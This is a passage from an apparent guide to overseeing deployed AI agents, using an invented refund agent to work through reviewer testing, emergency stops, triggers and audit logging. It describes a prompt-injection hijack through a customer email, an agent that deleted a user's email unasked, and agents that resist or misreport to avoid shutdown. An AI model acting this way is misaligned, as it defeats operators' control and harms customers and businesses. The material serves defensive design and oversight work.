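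Most of the experiments involve programmers or short laboratory tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. The retailer can't assume its reviewers will match the success rates in these studies, so it has to measure their performance itself.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate), and says a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Suppose the retailer's staff review all 300 daily refunds of $50 or more.

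| Reviewer | Wrong refunds among the 300 | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors | 3 | 2.4 on average | 0.8% |
| Catches none | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Careful, but the agent made no errors | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An employee who never reads anything can have the same override rate as a careful one whose agent made no mistakes. A reviewer who refused three good refunds at random and approved all three bad ones would even have a higher rate, 1%, than anyone in the table. If the rate falls over a year, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading.

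The rate is more useful for comparing people who handle the same mix of requests, and IMDA suggests such comparisons to find reviewers whose decisions differ from their peers'. Even then, the retailer needs weeks of data, because if two employees split the 300 requests, one who catches 80% of errors would still have no overrides on about 30% of days.

Response times can reveal the most careless approvals. If checking a refund properly takes three minutes, an employee who approves one in five seconds hasn't opened the photo. But a long response time may only mean that the employee was away. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, so clicks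 or keystrokes would be a poor measure of attention.

The retailer can test its reviewers directly by writing refund requests that it knows to be wrong, mixing them in with the real ones and counting how many of the planted ones the reviewers refuse. The enforcement point has to recognise the planted requests and block payment even if a reviewer approves them. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight but doesn't mention this method, which is essentially the one Anthropic used on its testers.

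If the reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted cases, or 60%, the 95% interval is wide with so few cases, running from roughly 39% to 78%. That rules out a catch rate of zero and, barely, one of 80%. If the retailer planted five cases a day for 20 days and the reviewers caught 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%. The extra reviews would take 15 minutes a day.

A catch rate, unlike an override rate, can be used to estimate the damage from missed errors. If there are three wrong refunds a day and reviewers catch 60% of them, about 36 a month get through. The catch rate also affects the refund amount at which review should start, because a review that catches only 60% of errors is worth its cost only for larger refunds.

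If the planted cases all have an obvious fault, such as a refund larger than the order, the score will be too high, and the enforcement point would have refused those refunds anyway. Better cases need judgement, such as a photo that shows a different sofa or an agent's summary that contradicts the customer's email. The retailer should also count how many good refunds the reviewers refuse, since someone who refuses everything would catch all 20 planted cases.

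Reviewers who know that tests occur may pay more attention, which inflates the score but also improves the review. The effect may not last long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The samples are small, but the results suggest that planting a few cases every day is better than running a large test once a year.

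### The false-assurance objection

Some critics think that requiring human review can do harm. In a 2022 critique of policies on government algorithms, the researcher Ben Green argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Citing Green, Mitchell and colleagues argue similarly that governance frameworks for agents list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

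*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. At the invented retailer, a manager who knows that a person approves every large refund might raise the agent's limits or skip other checks. If the reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the retailer would have been safer with tighter limits and no reviewer. It would also be unfair to blame the employee who approved a mistaken refund. The six agencies want deployers to assign responsibility for errors clearly, which is reasonable only if the responsible person had a fair chance of spotting them.

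One option is to let software handle routine approvals. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the commands in the study of 1,053 testers. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 90%. The check does less well on subtler cases. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Both Anthropic articles still recommend human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure. Automated checks of commands also can't establish physical facts, such as whether a sofa arrived broken.

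Another reply is that reviewers do poorly because the review process is poorly designed. Hossain and colleagues cut harmful approvals from 55% to 24% by changing only what reviewers saw. This is encouraging, but each volunteer made just 12 decisions, so the study can't show whether the gain would last through a full day of reviewing refunds.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an organisation has to show that human oversight works before relying on it. This seems the strongest position, and testing reviewers with planted errors makes it practical even for a company as small as the retailer. A record that reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors last month gives an auditor more to judge than a rule that a person approves every refund above $500. If reviewers still miss many planted errors after the retailer has improved its approval requests and training, it shouldn't count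 them as a safeguard, and should lower the amounts that the agent can propose.

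## Building and testing an emergency stop

Reviewers will miss some bad actions and never see others, so a deployer also needs an emergency stop to limit how long a fault can continue. The guidance broadly supports this but gives little detail on how fast the stop must work or who should operate it.

### How the documents word it

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cover the idea of a "kill switch" in several recommendations, without using the term. They recommend that people be able to interrupt an agent during a task, that monitoring software be able to pause it, and that rate limits cut off long-running tasks. "Trigger-action protocols" should automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Developers should also build in a way to return to an earlier version that behaved well.

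A deployer could follow all of this guidance and still have no single control that stops everything an agent is doing. The advice on permissions is also easy to miss because it appears in a list about third-party components. Restoring an earlier version repairs the agent but doesn't recover money it has already paid out.

IMDA asks for "mechanisms and procedures to take agents offline" when they malfunction, and matches the response to the severity of the alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require a temporary halt until a person has looked at it. For a catastrophic malfunction or compromise, IMDA suggests termination, with a fallback to take over the work. These distinctions are useful to designers because a halt that staff can easily reverse needs much less justification than a termination.

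OWASP covers shutdown under "rogue agents", the tenth risk on its list (ASI10). Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents* applies the entry to a personal health-data agent and quotes its containment measure, "kill-switches and credential revocation to instantly disable rogue agents". Deployers should then quarantine a suspicious agent in a sandbox and examine it there. Other measures divide agents into zones, with strict rules for communication between zones, and use "watchdog" agents to check other agents.

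OWASP's description of a rogue agent varies. Sotiropoulos and colleagues emphasise misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, and give the Replit deletion as their example. The definition Velida quotes also includes misconfiguration, prompt injection and compromised components. The broader definition is better for an emergency plan because staff can't be expected to identify the cause in the first minute.

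Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act doesn't define a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

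| Document | What it asks for | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guide | Interruption, automatic limits on permissions, rate limits, rollback | Not stated |
| IMDA | Taking agents offline; a halt or termination, depending on severity | "Real-time" |
| OWASP, ASI10 | Kill switches, credential revocation, quarantine | "Instantly" |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Means to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity | "Rapidly" |
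| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A stop button or similar procedure leading to a safe state | Not stated |

None of these passages gives a time in seconds or minutes. The AI Act comes closest to naming a role by requiring deployers to choose competent overseers. The six agencies tell organisations to test their incident response plans and teams "regularly" but don't give an interval.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), a draft security addendum from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, does little to change these findings. It supplements guidelines from 2024, whose companion guide offers measures that system owners "may consider". That wording is too weak to support a claim that a deployer must have an emergency stop.

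### Stops that came too late

OpenClaw is an open-source personal-assistant agent that takes instructions through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email in bulk, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

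IMDA advises against leaving OpenClaw unsupervised for extended periods, but Yue was watching it and still had no working stop within reach. A chat message telling an agent to stop is more text for the model, which may not process it until the current step ends and may not follow it even then. Many email services let a user withdraw a program's access from any device. Doing so might have worked, but few people would think of it while their inbox was emptying.

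A much more expensive case involved ordinary trading software. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes security guidance, a defective system at the US firm Knight Capital made unintended trades for 45 minutes in 2012 before operators could intervene. The firm had no automated kill switch and lost $440 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order on the case adds that staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and that one attempted fix, removing new code from seven servers where it was working properly, made the problem worse. Staff needed a way to stop the system before looking for the fault.

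Models have interfered with their own shutdown in some tests, and the six agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. The emergency stop must therefore work without the agent's cooperation.

### Working out how fast the stop must be

Suppose an attacker hijacks the example refund agent through a complaint, just after a faulty rule update has disabled the checks on each order. The agent starts looping and issues five $40 refunds every second. An employee notices after five minutes, and stopping the agent takes another minute. In those six minutes, the agent pays out 1,800 refunds worth $72,000.

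The retailer loses $60,000 of this before anyone notices the problem. Halving the stopping time would save $6,000, while halving the detection time would save $30,000. Capping refunds at ten a minute at the enforcement point would save far more than either, because the agent would pay only 60 refunds, worth $2,400, in the same six minutes.

| | No cap | Ten refunds a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per minute | $12,000 | $400 |
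| Loss in six minutes | $72,000 | $2,400 |
| Time until the loss reaches $5,000 | 25 seconds | 12.5 minutes |

The last row shows how quickly the retailer must stop the agent, a time limit the documents don't specify. If the retailer can afford to lose $5,000 in one incident, then without a cap it has 25 seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent, which no employee can promise to do. With the cap it has 12.5 minutes, which is realistic for someone on duty but tight for someone who has to wake up and find a laptop.

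The cap has to apply to all copies of the agent combined. If the agent started five sub-agents and each of the six had its own cap, an attacker could get 60 refunds a minute. An attacker could also stay under the cap at nine refunds a minute and collect $21,600 an hour, so the retailer also needs a limit over a longer period, such as the daily ceiling of $60,000 on small refunds.

Caps on payments don't limit other kinds of damage. A single email can contain the details of 10,000 customers, so the retailer would also need to limit how many records the agent can read for one request.

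### The layers of a stop

**Pausing new steps.** The quickest layer is a setting in the enforcement point that refuses every call. It takes effect before the agent's next action, and staff can reverse it if the pause was a mistake. But it can't recall a payment that has already passed through, and it doesn't stop calls that bypass the enforcement point. The agent also keeps running, so it can still plan and start sub-agents.

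**Ending running processes and sub-agents.** The hard part of shutting down the programs themselves is finding them all. The six agencies recommend a registry of trusted agents that operators periodically compare with the agents that are running. A periodic comparison could miss a sub-agent that has just started, so the software that launches sub-agents should register each one immediately and link it to its parent, which lets the emergency stop follow the links to find it.

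An agent may also restart after someone shuts it down. Velida's hosting platform restarts the agent's software after three failed health checks. That is sensible after a crash, but on some platforms a similar setting would also restart an agent that staff had shut down on purpose. Even if the agent stays off, an attacker who has copied its credentials can use them without it.

**Revoking credentials.** Velida's kill switch disables the agent's identity in Microsoft's login system. The rest of the application keeps working because the agent has its own identity rather than sharing the application's.

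Revoking an agent's credentials may leave some access open. NHIMG advises deployers to also end any sessions that other services opened based on the agent's identity, and to clear credentials stored by the programs that distribute its tasks. Velida writes that existing tokens stop working immediately, but this depends on the service receiving them. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether it has been revoked. At such a service, a token that lasts an hour could work for up to an hour after the stop. Verifying authorisation on every request, as the six agencies advise, would close this gap, provided that the check uses current revocation data.

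**Cutting network access** works even if staff don't know which credentials the agent holds, but it doesn't stop jobs that other systems have already accepted. If the agent runs on a vendor's computers, a retailer can only block it from the retailer's own systems. The connections that send log entries off the machine and let investigators in need to stay open.

**Cancelling queued work** is the only layer that might get money back. If the invented retailer's payment software sends refunds to the bank once an hour, staff could cancel most of the 1,800 refunds before the software sends them. Staff should hold the queue and sort through it, because it will also contain honest customers' refunds. This layer alone would not stop the agent from filling the queue again.

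Other software may keep acting on what an agent wrote after the agent is stopped. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order too much or too little stock. Stopping that agent wouldn't correct the figure or cancel the orders.

Ending an agent's process erases anything held only in memory, such as the text the model was working on and the calls it was about to make. Staff should therefore suspend the agent and copy this material before ending the process. They should block payments before copying anything, because copying evidence does not stop a payment from going through.

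NHIMG recommends starting with "the narrowest reliable kill switch" and then expanding outward. It starts with the agent's token, but for the refund agent the enforcement point is a better place to begin, because that is where the money leaves. The retailer's plan might look like this, with times it has chosen for itself:

```
EMERGENCY STOP: refund agent

Within 10 seconds  Refuse every call (one button)

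Within 2 minutes   Suspend the agent and all sub-agents
                   Turn off automatic restarts
                   Hold refunds and emails not yet sent

Within 10 minutes  Revoke the agent's credentials
                   End every session opened with them
                   Block its network access, except to the
                   log store and the investigators
                   Copy its memory and pending calls
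                   End the suspended processes

Within 1 hour      List the systems that used its output
                   Tell the payment provider and any
                   outside company affected
```

The last step is necessary because a deployer's emergency stop doesn't reach other organisations' systems. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) expects organisations' agents to interact increasingly with those of customers, suppliers and partners, including unknown ones, and warns that these interactions can cause failures. If the refund agent had told a courier's agent to collect 1,800 kettles, stopping the refund agent wouldn't cancel the collections, so the retailer would have to call the courier.

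### When an abrupt halt does more harm

To refund the kettle, the agent issues the payment and then adds a note to the customer's record. If someone stops it between these two steps, the money has gone but the record doesn't show it, and an employee who later picks up the claim might pay it again. A controlled halt avoids this by letting the agent finish its current request and giving it no new ones.

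A controlled halt is suitable when letting the agent take one more step is likely to do less harm than leaving a step half-finished. It would be a mistake during the hijack, because every extra second costs $200, while an employee can check an interrupted refund in a few minutes. If the agent had merely started quoting last year's returns policy, the retailer could let it finish the requests in hand.

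Stopping an agent halfway through updating software on a hundred servers leaves fifty on the old version and fifty on the new one, and they may not work together. To reach the "safe state" in Article 14, the builder has to decide in advance, for each kind of task, whether a stop should complete the work or reverse it. Many databases can group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but an agent that works across several systems usually has no such protection.

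The six agencies recommend "graceful degradation", meaning that a system keeps some functions running when others fail. For example, the refund agent can still look up orders during an outage. If an attacker hijacks the agent, the retailer should turn those remaining functions off too, because the attacker could use them to collect customer data.

IMDA's suggestion of a fallback is hard to carry out. At three minutes a request, two employees working eight-hour days could clear 320 of the 2,000 requests on the first day, leaving 1,680. The retailer should therefore decide beforehand which requests to handle first and whom it can bring in to help. Employees should also practice the fallback, because people lose skills they don't use.

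### Who may stop the agent

In IMDA's example of how to divide responsibilities, senior leaders set the escalation process and security staff respond to incidents. That works for planning, but an escalation process can be too slow for the first minute of an incident. If an employee at the invented retailer notices the runaway refunds and spends ten minutes getting a manager's permission to act, the uncapped loop costs the company another $120,000.

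Anyone on shift should therefore be able to press the first button without asking, as it only blocks new calls. The later steps can stay with trained security staff, because revoking the wrong credential or deleting evidence does lasting damage. The retailer should also promise in writing not to penalise anyone for a good-faith false alarm. Otherwise employees will hesitate for the same reason they would hesitate to stop a production line.

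The refund agent works through the night, so someone has to be reachable overnight, with a second person in case the first doesn't answer. Both need accounts that work even if the company's normal login system is down. The agent must have no access to the stop or its settings. The six agencies similarly want to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

IMDA recommends giving users a contact they can alert when an agent malfunctions. Customers can usefully warn about rude emails or missing refunds, but they are less likely to report errors that benefit them, such as being paid twice.

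If the retailer buys its agent from a vendor, it should find out before signing the contract who can stop the agent. A vendor support line that is closed overnight is not enough for an emergency. At a minimum, the retailer should be able to block payments without the vendor's help.

### Automatic triggers and false alarms

An automatic trigger pauses or restricts an agent without waiting for a person. IMDA's examples of alerts that could activate one are attempted unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls within a set time. The health-data agent normally makes one to three tool calls per turn, and Velida suggests treating more than five as suspicious and more than ten as "almost certainly rogue".

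Those numbers wouldn't suit the refund agent, which makes four calls for an ordinary refund and more when it has to examine old orders. The retailer would have to run the agent for a few weeks under close review and set its limits from the results. It might arrive at something like this:

| Trigger | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| More than 10 refunds in a minute | Delay the excess |
| More than 30 refund calls in a minute | Pause all refunds and alert the person on duty |
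| More than 15 tool calls on one request | Pause that request |
| A call to a tool the agent isn't allowed to use | Pause that request and alert security staff |
| An attempt to change its own permissions | Pause the agent and revoke its credentials |
| No monitoring data for two minutes | Pause payments |

In the hijacking example, the agent would exceed 30 refund calls after about six seconds. By then, the cap would have let ten refunds through, for a loss of $400.

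The first two rows show why a cap and a halt need different limits. The refund agent handles about 1.4 requests a minute on average, but suppose the busiest hour brings four times as many. Chance alone would then push the count above ten in one or two minutes of that hour. A cap that only delays the excess would make a few customers wait an extra minute, but a halt at the same limit would give staff at least one false alarm to investigate on most days. Chance would almost never produce 30 requests in a minute, though a product recall might.

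False alarms with this agent cost the retailer little. A ten-minute pause delays about 14 requests. If each delay costs $1 in extra enquiries, and the employee who checks the alarm costs $25 an hour, one false alarm costs about $18. The retailer could have a false alarm every day for ten years and spend less than the $72,000 it would lose in a single uncapped hijack.

The larger problem is that employees who have dismissed fifty false alarms will probably dismiss a real one too, much as reviewers approve requests out of habit, or they may raise the limit so that the alarm goes off less often. An attacker could also take the refund service offline by sending a burst of fake claims to set off a sensitive trigger. If this happened, the retailer could pause only requests from new customers, or reject the repeated messages before they reached the agent.

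A trigger also detects only what it measures. Velida's platform checks every 30 seconds whether the agent's software is responding, but an agent can pass those checks while giving bad health advice. Velida lists several other warning signs, such as an agent opening food records to answer a question about sleep. A fixed limit can't easily detect that, so a second model or a person would have to compare the question with the records the agent opened.

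### Rehearsing the stop

Velida's article illustrates why it helps to rehearse an emergency stop. Its emergency instructions list two commands for disabling the agent. The first disables the agent's account. The second, judging by its name, changes whether devices can sign in without a user, and it isn't clear that this would stop the agent. A reader who copied only the second command into an emergency plan might not find out whether it works until an emergency.

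A rehearsal should measure the time from the button press to the agent's last successful action, because payments may continue after the screen shows "stopped". The invented retailer could run a copy of the agent that sends a one-cent refund to a test account every second, then have an employee press the button. If the last refund arrives 74 seconds later, the same delay at the hijacked agent's rate would cost $14,800 without a cap and about $490 with one.

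The test has to cover the cases most likely to go wrong:

- A sub-agent is running when the employee presses the button.
- The retailer tries the agent's old token after revoking it, to confirm that every service refuses it.
- A refund is halfway through, with the money sent but no note on the record.
- The hosting platform tries to restart the agent.
- The alarm goes off at night and the first person on call doesn't answer.

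The six agencies suggest "chaos testing" during development, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. The retailer could disconnect its monitoring software and check that payments pause after two minutes. It should run most of these tests on a copy of the system first. Some faults, such as a missing permission, may exist only in the live system, so the retailer should also test that occasionally, at a quiet hour.

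Detection also needs testing, since the time it took accounted for most of the $72,000. The retailer could start the one-cent loop without warning the people on shift, then record how long they take to notice. Staff should know in general that such tests happen, and the security team should be ready to end the exercise if someone starts taking drastic steps.

The guidance doesn't set an interval between tests, so the deployer has to choose one. Every three months seems reasonable for an agent that handles money, with an extra test whenever the retailer adds a tool, changes the model or switches payment provider. IMDA's triggers for a change review, which include model updates and tool modifications, can also be used as triggers for repeating the test. Staff turnover is worth adding, because the plan is of little use if everyone who has practised it has left.

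### Restarting the agent

Restarting after a temporary halt can be simple. If the person on duty finds that a product recall caused the burst of refunds, they can turn payments back on and note the reason. After a termination, someone other than the person under pressure to clear the backlog should decide whether to restart the agent.

Velida describes the identity-based kill switch as a toggle that staff can turn back on. This is fine after a false alarm, but after an attack it would restore the same access that the attacker may have used, so the retailer should instead issue new credentials and replace the agent. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* reports that Singapore's advisory on OpenClaw and similar agents recommends recovering from a "known-good baseline" after a compromise, meaning a saved version that the organisation has reason to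 trust.

For the refund agent, the baseline has to include the instructions, tools, permissions and rules, as well as the model. The agent's memory needs particular care because an attacker may have planted instructions there. If the retailer restores last night's memory but the attacker got in last week, the planted instructions come back too. Starting with an empty memory is safer, and a refund agent that can look up orders loses little by it.

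The email that caused the hijack is probably still in the inbox. If the retailer restarts the agent without removing that email, the agent may read it again and resume the loop. Staff should identify the email, search for similar ones, and review the held requests before the agent reads them.

The same advisory recommends "negative testing" before deployment, which means confirming that a system refuses what it should. The retailer can repeat this before a restart by sending the repaired agent a copy of the hostile email in a sandbox, along with some ordinary claims. The retailer should also try the forbidden refunds directly at the enforcement point, because if only the model refuses them, the faulty rule is still in place.

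If nobody can establish the cause, the retailer could go back to the cautious start of 100 requests a day and let the agent read orders and draft replies while employees issue the refunds. When the agent starts paying refunds again, the retailer should lower the cap of ten refunds a minute, which would be far too high for so few requests.

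## Choosing what to log

After an attacker hijacks the invented refund agent, the retailer's staff have to find the email that caused the hijacking. They can do this only if the log shows which email the agent was handling when it made each payment. Nobody can add that detail afterwards, so a deployer has to decide what to log before anything goes wrong.

The simplest way to choose is to list the questions an investigator will ask and work out which fields would answer them. Four questions cover most incidents: what happened, whose authority the agent acted on, what information it relied on, and who approved the action.

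### Four questions to start from

The record of each action needs to include the tool the agent used, the details it passed to the tool, the time and the result. If the agent requests a refund, for example, the result has to come from the payment software, because the bank may have refused the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging tool results in a form people can read. Someone investigating a problem can understand "Bank refused refund: card expired" much more quickly than "error 54".

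The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because they list every action under a trusted agent's name. Each log entry therefore has to show who or what prompted the agent, as well as the agent's name.

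The agencies want logs to show which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. The version of a document can matter as much as which document it was. Cyber Sierra, a company described in IMDA's framework, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires and found that it gave inaccurate answers when the files held several versions of the same document, some of them expired. If the refund agent quoted last year's returns policy, a reviewer couldn't spot the mistake from a log entry that recorded only "returns policy".

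The log should record **who approved each action**. For the $620 sofa, this is an employee. For the $38 kettle, it is a rule, so the record should name the rule and its version.

### What each document asks for

The six-agency guide has the longest list. The agencies recommend monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions. They also want deployers to log changes of identity and privilege and to keep a unified audit log of exchanges between agents. The first list covers what to monitor, and the agencies recommend "comprehensive logs" separately. A deployer could therefore follow the wording by watching an agent's reasoning live without storing it, but investigators would then have little evidence to examine.

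The agencies admit that comprehensive logging is difficult. Long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce huge logs, and much of the content is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. The agencies recommend "storage-efficient" methods that don't lose critical information, but don't define which information is critical.

Under IMDA's approach, a deployer first decides whether the log is for live intervention, debugging or connecting components, and then chooses what to record, starting with high-risk activities such as payments and database updates. The refund agent's payments would get full records, while order lookups might get one line each. To help locate faults, IMDA also suggests monitoring three layers separately: what passes between user and agent, what passes between agent and tools, and the model's reasoning. If the customer wrote "$38" and the tool received "$380",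 the error arose between the first layer and the second.

NIST's SP 800-53 is older and more exact. Its control AU-3 requires each record to include the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. A record of the sofa refund could meet these requirements without showing which email triggered the refund or why the agent thought it was due. An agent's deployer will need the optional extension AU-3(1), which lets an organisation add its own fields.

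The only legal requirement here is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, under which high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. Article 12 doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or reasoning. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

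| Document | Contents it names | What the deployer must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Six-agency guide | Tool use and results, sources retrieved, privilege changes, exchanges between agents; monitoring of prompts, memory and reasoning | Exact fields, and how much of the monitored material to store |
| IMDA | High-risk activities first; delegations of authority; the capacity in which an agent acts | Almost all fields, based on purpose |
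| NIST SP 800-53, AU-3 | Type, time, place, source, outcome, identities | Anything specific to agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Events relevant to risk, modification and monitoring | Which events those are, except in biometric identification |

Article 12 mainly binds providers, since it concerns what the system can record. If the retailer gave the refund agent a high-risk task, such as assessing creditworthiness, the retailer would have to decide which log fields the phrase "events relevant for" covers.

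### The logging standards still in progress

Two technical standards are meant to help with that translation. The first is ISO/IEC 24970, from the two main international standards bodies. In the draft that went to a vote in November 2025, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event-type code, the data itself and a severity level. The example event types include "user override", so the log should record an employee's refusal of a refund as well as the agent's request.

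The draft's main test is risk, which an organisation "shall" consider when it decides which events to detect, which are relevant and which to log. The system's technical documentation must, where applicable, explain and justify those choices, the accuracy of the timestamps and any limits on storage. It must also specify what the system does if the log runs out of room. For the refund agent, a sensible response is to stop paying refunds, because otherwise it would send money with no record.

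Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft. *Artificial intelligence*, an undated project page from Germany's standards body, DIN, gives the international text a 2026 date but still lists the European version as a final draft. The Slovenian catalogue entry for the European version gives a publication date of June 2027, which would be less than six months before the Act's first high-risk duties begin.

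The second standard, prEN 18229-1, deals with Article 12 directly. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so a company can't follow the European text without the international one. The draft's headings follow Article 12 closely, with separate clauses on events that point to hazards, substantial modifications and problems after sale, and on events that help deployers monitor the system.

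Two of the draft's ideas would be useful to any deployer. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* explains that the draft separates changes inside a system, such as its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as its users or environment. If the retailer opened a store in a new country, that might explain a sudden rise in the refund agent's mistakes, but it wouldn't appear in a log of the agent's calls. The draft also has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log because, as ISO/IEC says, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running".

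According to Smith, the international standard provides the technical content, while the European one creates a presumption of conformity through its link to the Act. A vendor that advertises compliance with ISO/IEC 24970 is therefore not claiming that its product meets Article 12. Until both texts are final, the vendor should name the draft it followed.

### Traces and delegated authority

Suppose the customer with the broken sofa has made other claims this year, so the refund agent starts a sub-agent to read the old orders. The agent and sub-agent make calls to several programs, each with its own log. To link them into a trace, each entry carries one identifier for the whole request, its own step number and the number of the step that started it:

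```
Trace 90417: sofa claim
  Step 1  Refund agent opens email M-88146
    Step 2  Agent reads order A-20931
    Step 3  Agent starts sub-agent
      Step 4  Sub-agent reads the customer's old orders
    Step 5  Agent requests $620 refund (held, approved, paid)
    Step 6  Agent adds a note to the customer's record
    Step 7  Agent emails the customer
```

The identifiers work only if every program passes them on. If the sub-agent started with a new trace number, step 4 would look like an unrelated search through a customer's orders, and a data thief's search would look the same.

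A trace shows what caused each step, but not whether the step was authorized. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend "recorded grant chains" and expiry times for delegation between agents. IMDA wants deployers to record delegations clearly, along with the capacity in which an agent acts, because the same agent may work independently in one case and for a named person in another.

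Suppose an employee asks the refund agent to look into a customer's history, and the agent passes the job to the sub-agent. The sub-agent's access token can identify both the employee and the sub-agent. RFC 8693, a 2020 internet standard for exchanging such tokens, has one field for the person whose authority is in use and another for the program now acting. The second field can also contain the earlier programs, nested in order. The log entry for step 4 could then read "sub-agent 2, for refund agent, for employee 204", and an auditor could check whether employee 204 had permission to see those orders.

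IMDA suggests connecting agents to existing monitoring tools and names OpenTelemetry, an open-source project with common formats for recording how requests move through software. OpenTelemetry calls each step in a trace a span. Its conventions for generative AI define spans for starting an agent, running a tool and calling a model, and standard names for the details of each span. The table shows how the versions of these conventions published in late 2025 would cover the sofa refund.

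| What the retailer wants to record | OpenTelemetry name |
|---|---|
| Type of step | `gen_ai.operation.name`, such as `invoke_agent` or `execute_tool` |
| Which agent | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
| Which tool, and which call to it | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` |
| Which conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Amount, order and card | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, off by default |
| Payment result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, off by default |
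| Approver, policy rule, grant of authority | No standard name |

A retailer that switched on these conventions and changed nothing else would know that the agent had called the refund tool but not how much it asked for. It would also have to invent its own names for the last row. The conventions still had "development" status, which means that names can change. In 2025 the project replaced the name for a model's supplier, so a saved search for the old name would have missed every new entry. (The Agent Control Standard's Trace layer depends on existing formats in the same way.)

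Tracing tools are mainly for finding faults, and many companies keep only a sample of traces to save money. A retailer that handles 2,000 requests a day and keeps 5% of traces would have traces for only 100 of those requests, and the trace for a disputed refund would probably be missing. The audit log should therefore record every payment and approval, even if the company discards the rest of the trace.

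### A complete record of one refund

The enforcement point is the best place to write the record, because it sees the call, applies the rule and receives the result. The model shouldn't write it, since a fooled model could write a false one. For the sofa, with the money going back to the card the customer used, the record might look like this:

```
RECORD 58213    Trace 90417    Step 5 (started by step 1)

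WHAT HAPPENED
  Action          issue_refund
  Details         order A-20931, $620.00, card ending 9026
  Requested       5 March 2026, 10:14:07 UTC
  Paid            5 March 2026, 10:31:54 UTC
  Result          accepted by bank, payment reference P-77120

ON WHOSE AUTHORITY
  Acting program  refund agent, copy 3
  Acting for      the retailer (not the customer)
  Grant           G-112: refunds up to the price paid
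                  from head of customer service, ends 31 March
  Prompted by     email M-88146 from customer C-5520

ON WHAT INFORMATION
  Order           A-20931, price $620.00, read 10:14:07
  Evidence        photo F-3307, fingerprint 9c41...e7
  Old orders      sub-agent's summary, step 4
  Returns policy  version 14
  Agent set-up    model, instructions and tools: release 31

WHO APPROVED IT
  Rule            refund rule, version 7:
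                  HOLD if total refunded on order is above $500
  Approver        employee 204
  Request shown   approval screen, copy S-6604
  Opened          10:28:40 (photo opened 10:29:15)
  Decision        approved 10:31:52
  Reason given    "Leg snapped at the joint, sofa matches order"
```

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the photo. If someone later swaps the photo, the code no longer matches. The record includes a release number for the agent's set-up. The retailer has to keep a description of each release, including the exact model, or in a year nobody will be able to tell which set-up the number refers to.

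A real system should write this record in stages. If the enforcement point waited until the payment was complete and crashed before writing anything, the retailer would have sent $620 and have no record of it. The enforcement point can write one entry when it holds the call, a second when the employee decides, a third just before it sends the payment and a fourth when the bank replies. If a payment has the third entry but not the fourth, staff need to check it with the bank.

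Refused calls need records too, since a refused request for $480 on a $38 kettle may be the only sign of an attack.

### What each missing field costs

Leaving a field out of a log rarely causes trouble until someone needs information that only that field would have recorded.

| Missing field | Question that nobody can answer |
|---|---|
| Trace and step numbers | What else did the agent do on this request, and did a sub-agent take part? |
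| Result from the bank | Did the customer get the money, or only an email promising it? |
| Grant | Was the agent allowed to pay this at the time, or was it using an expired permission? |
| Prompting email | Did hidden instructions cause the refund, and who sent them? |
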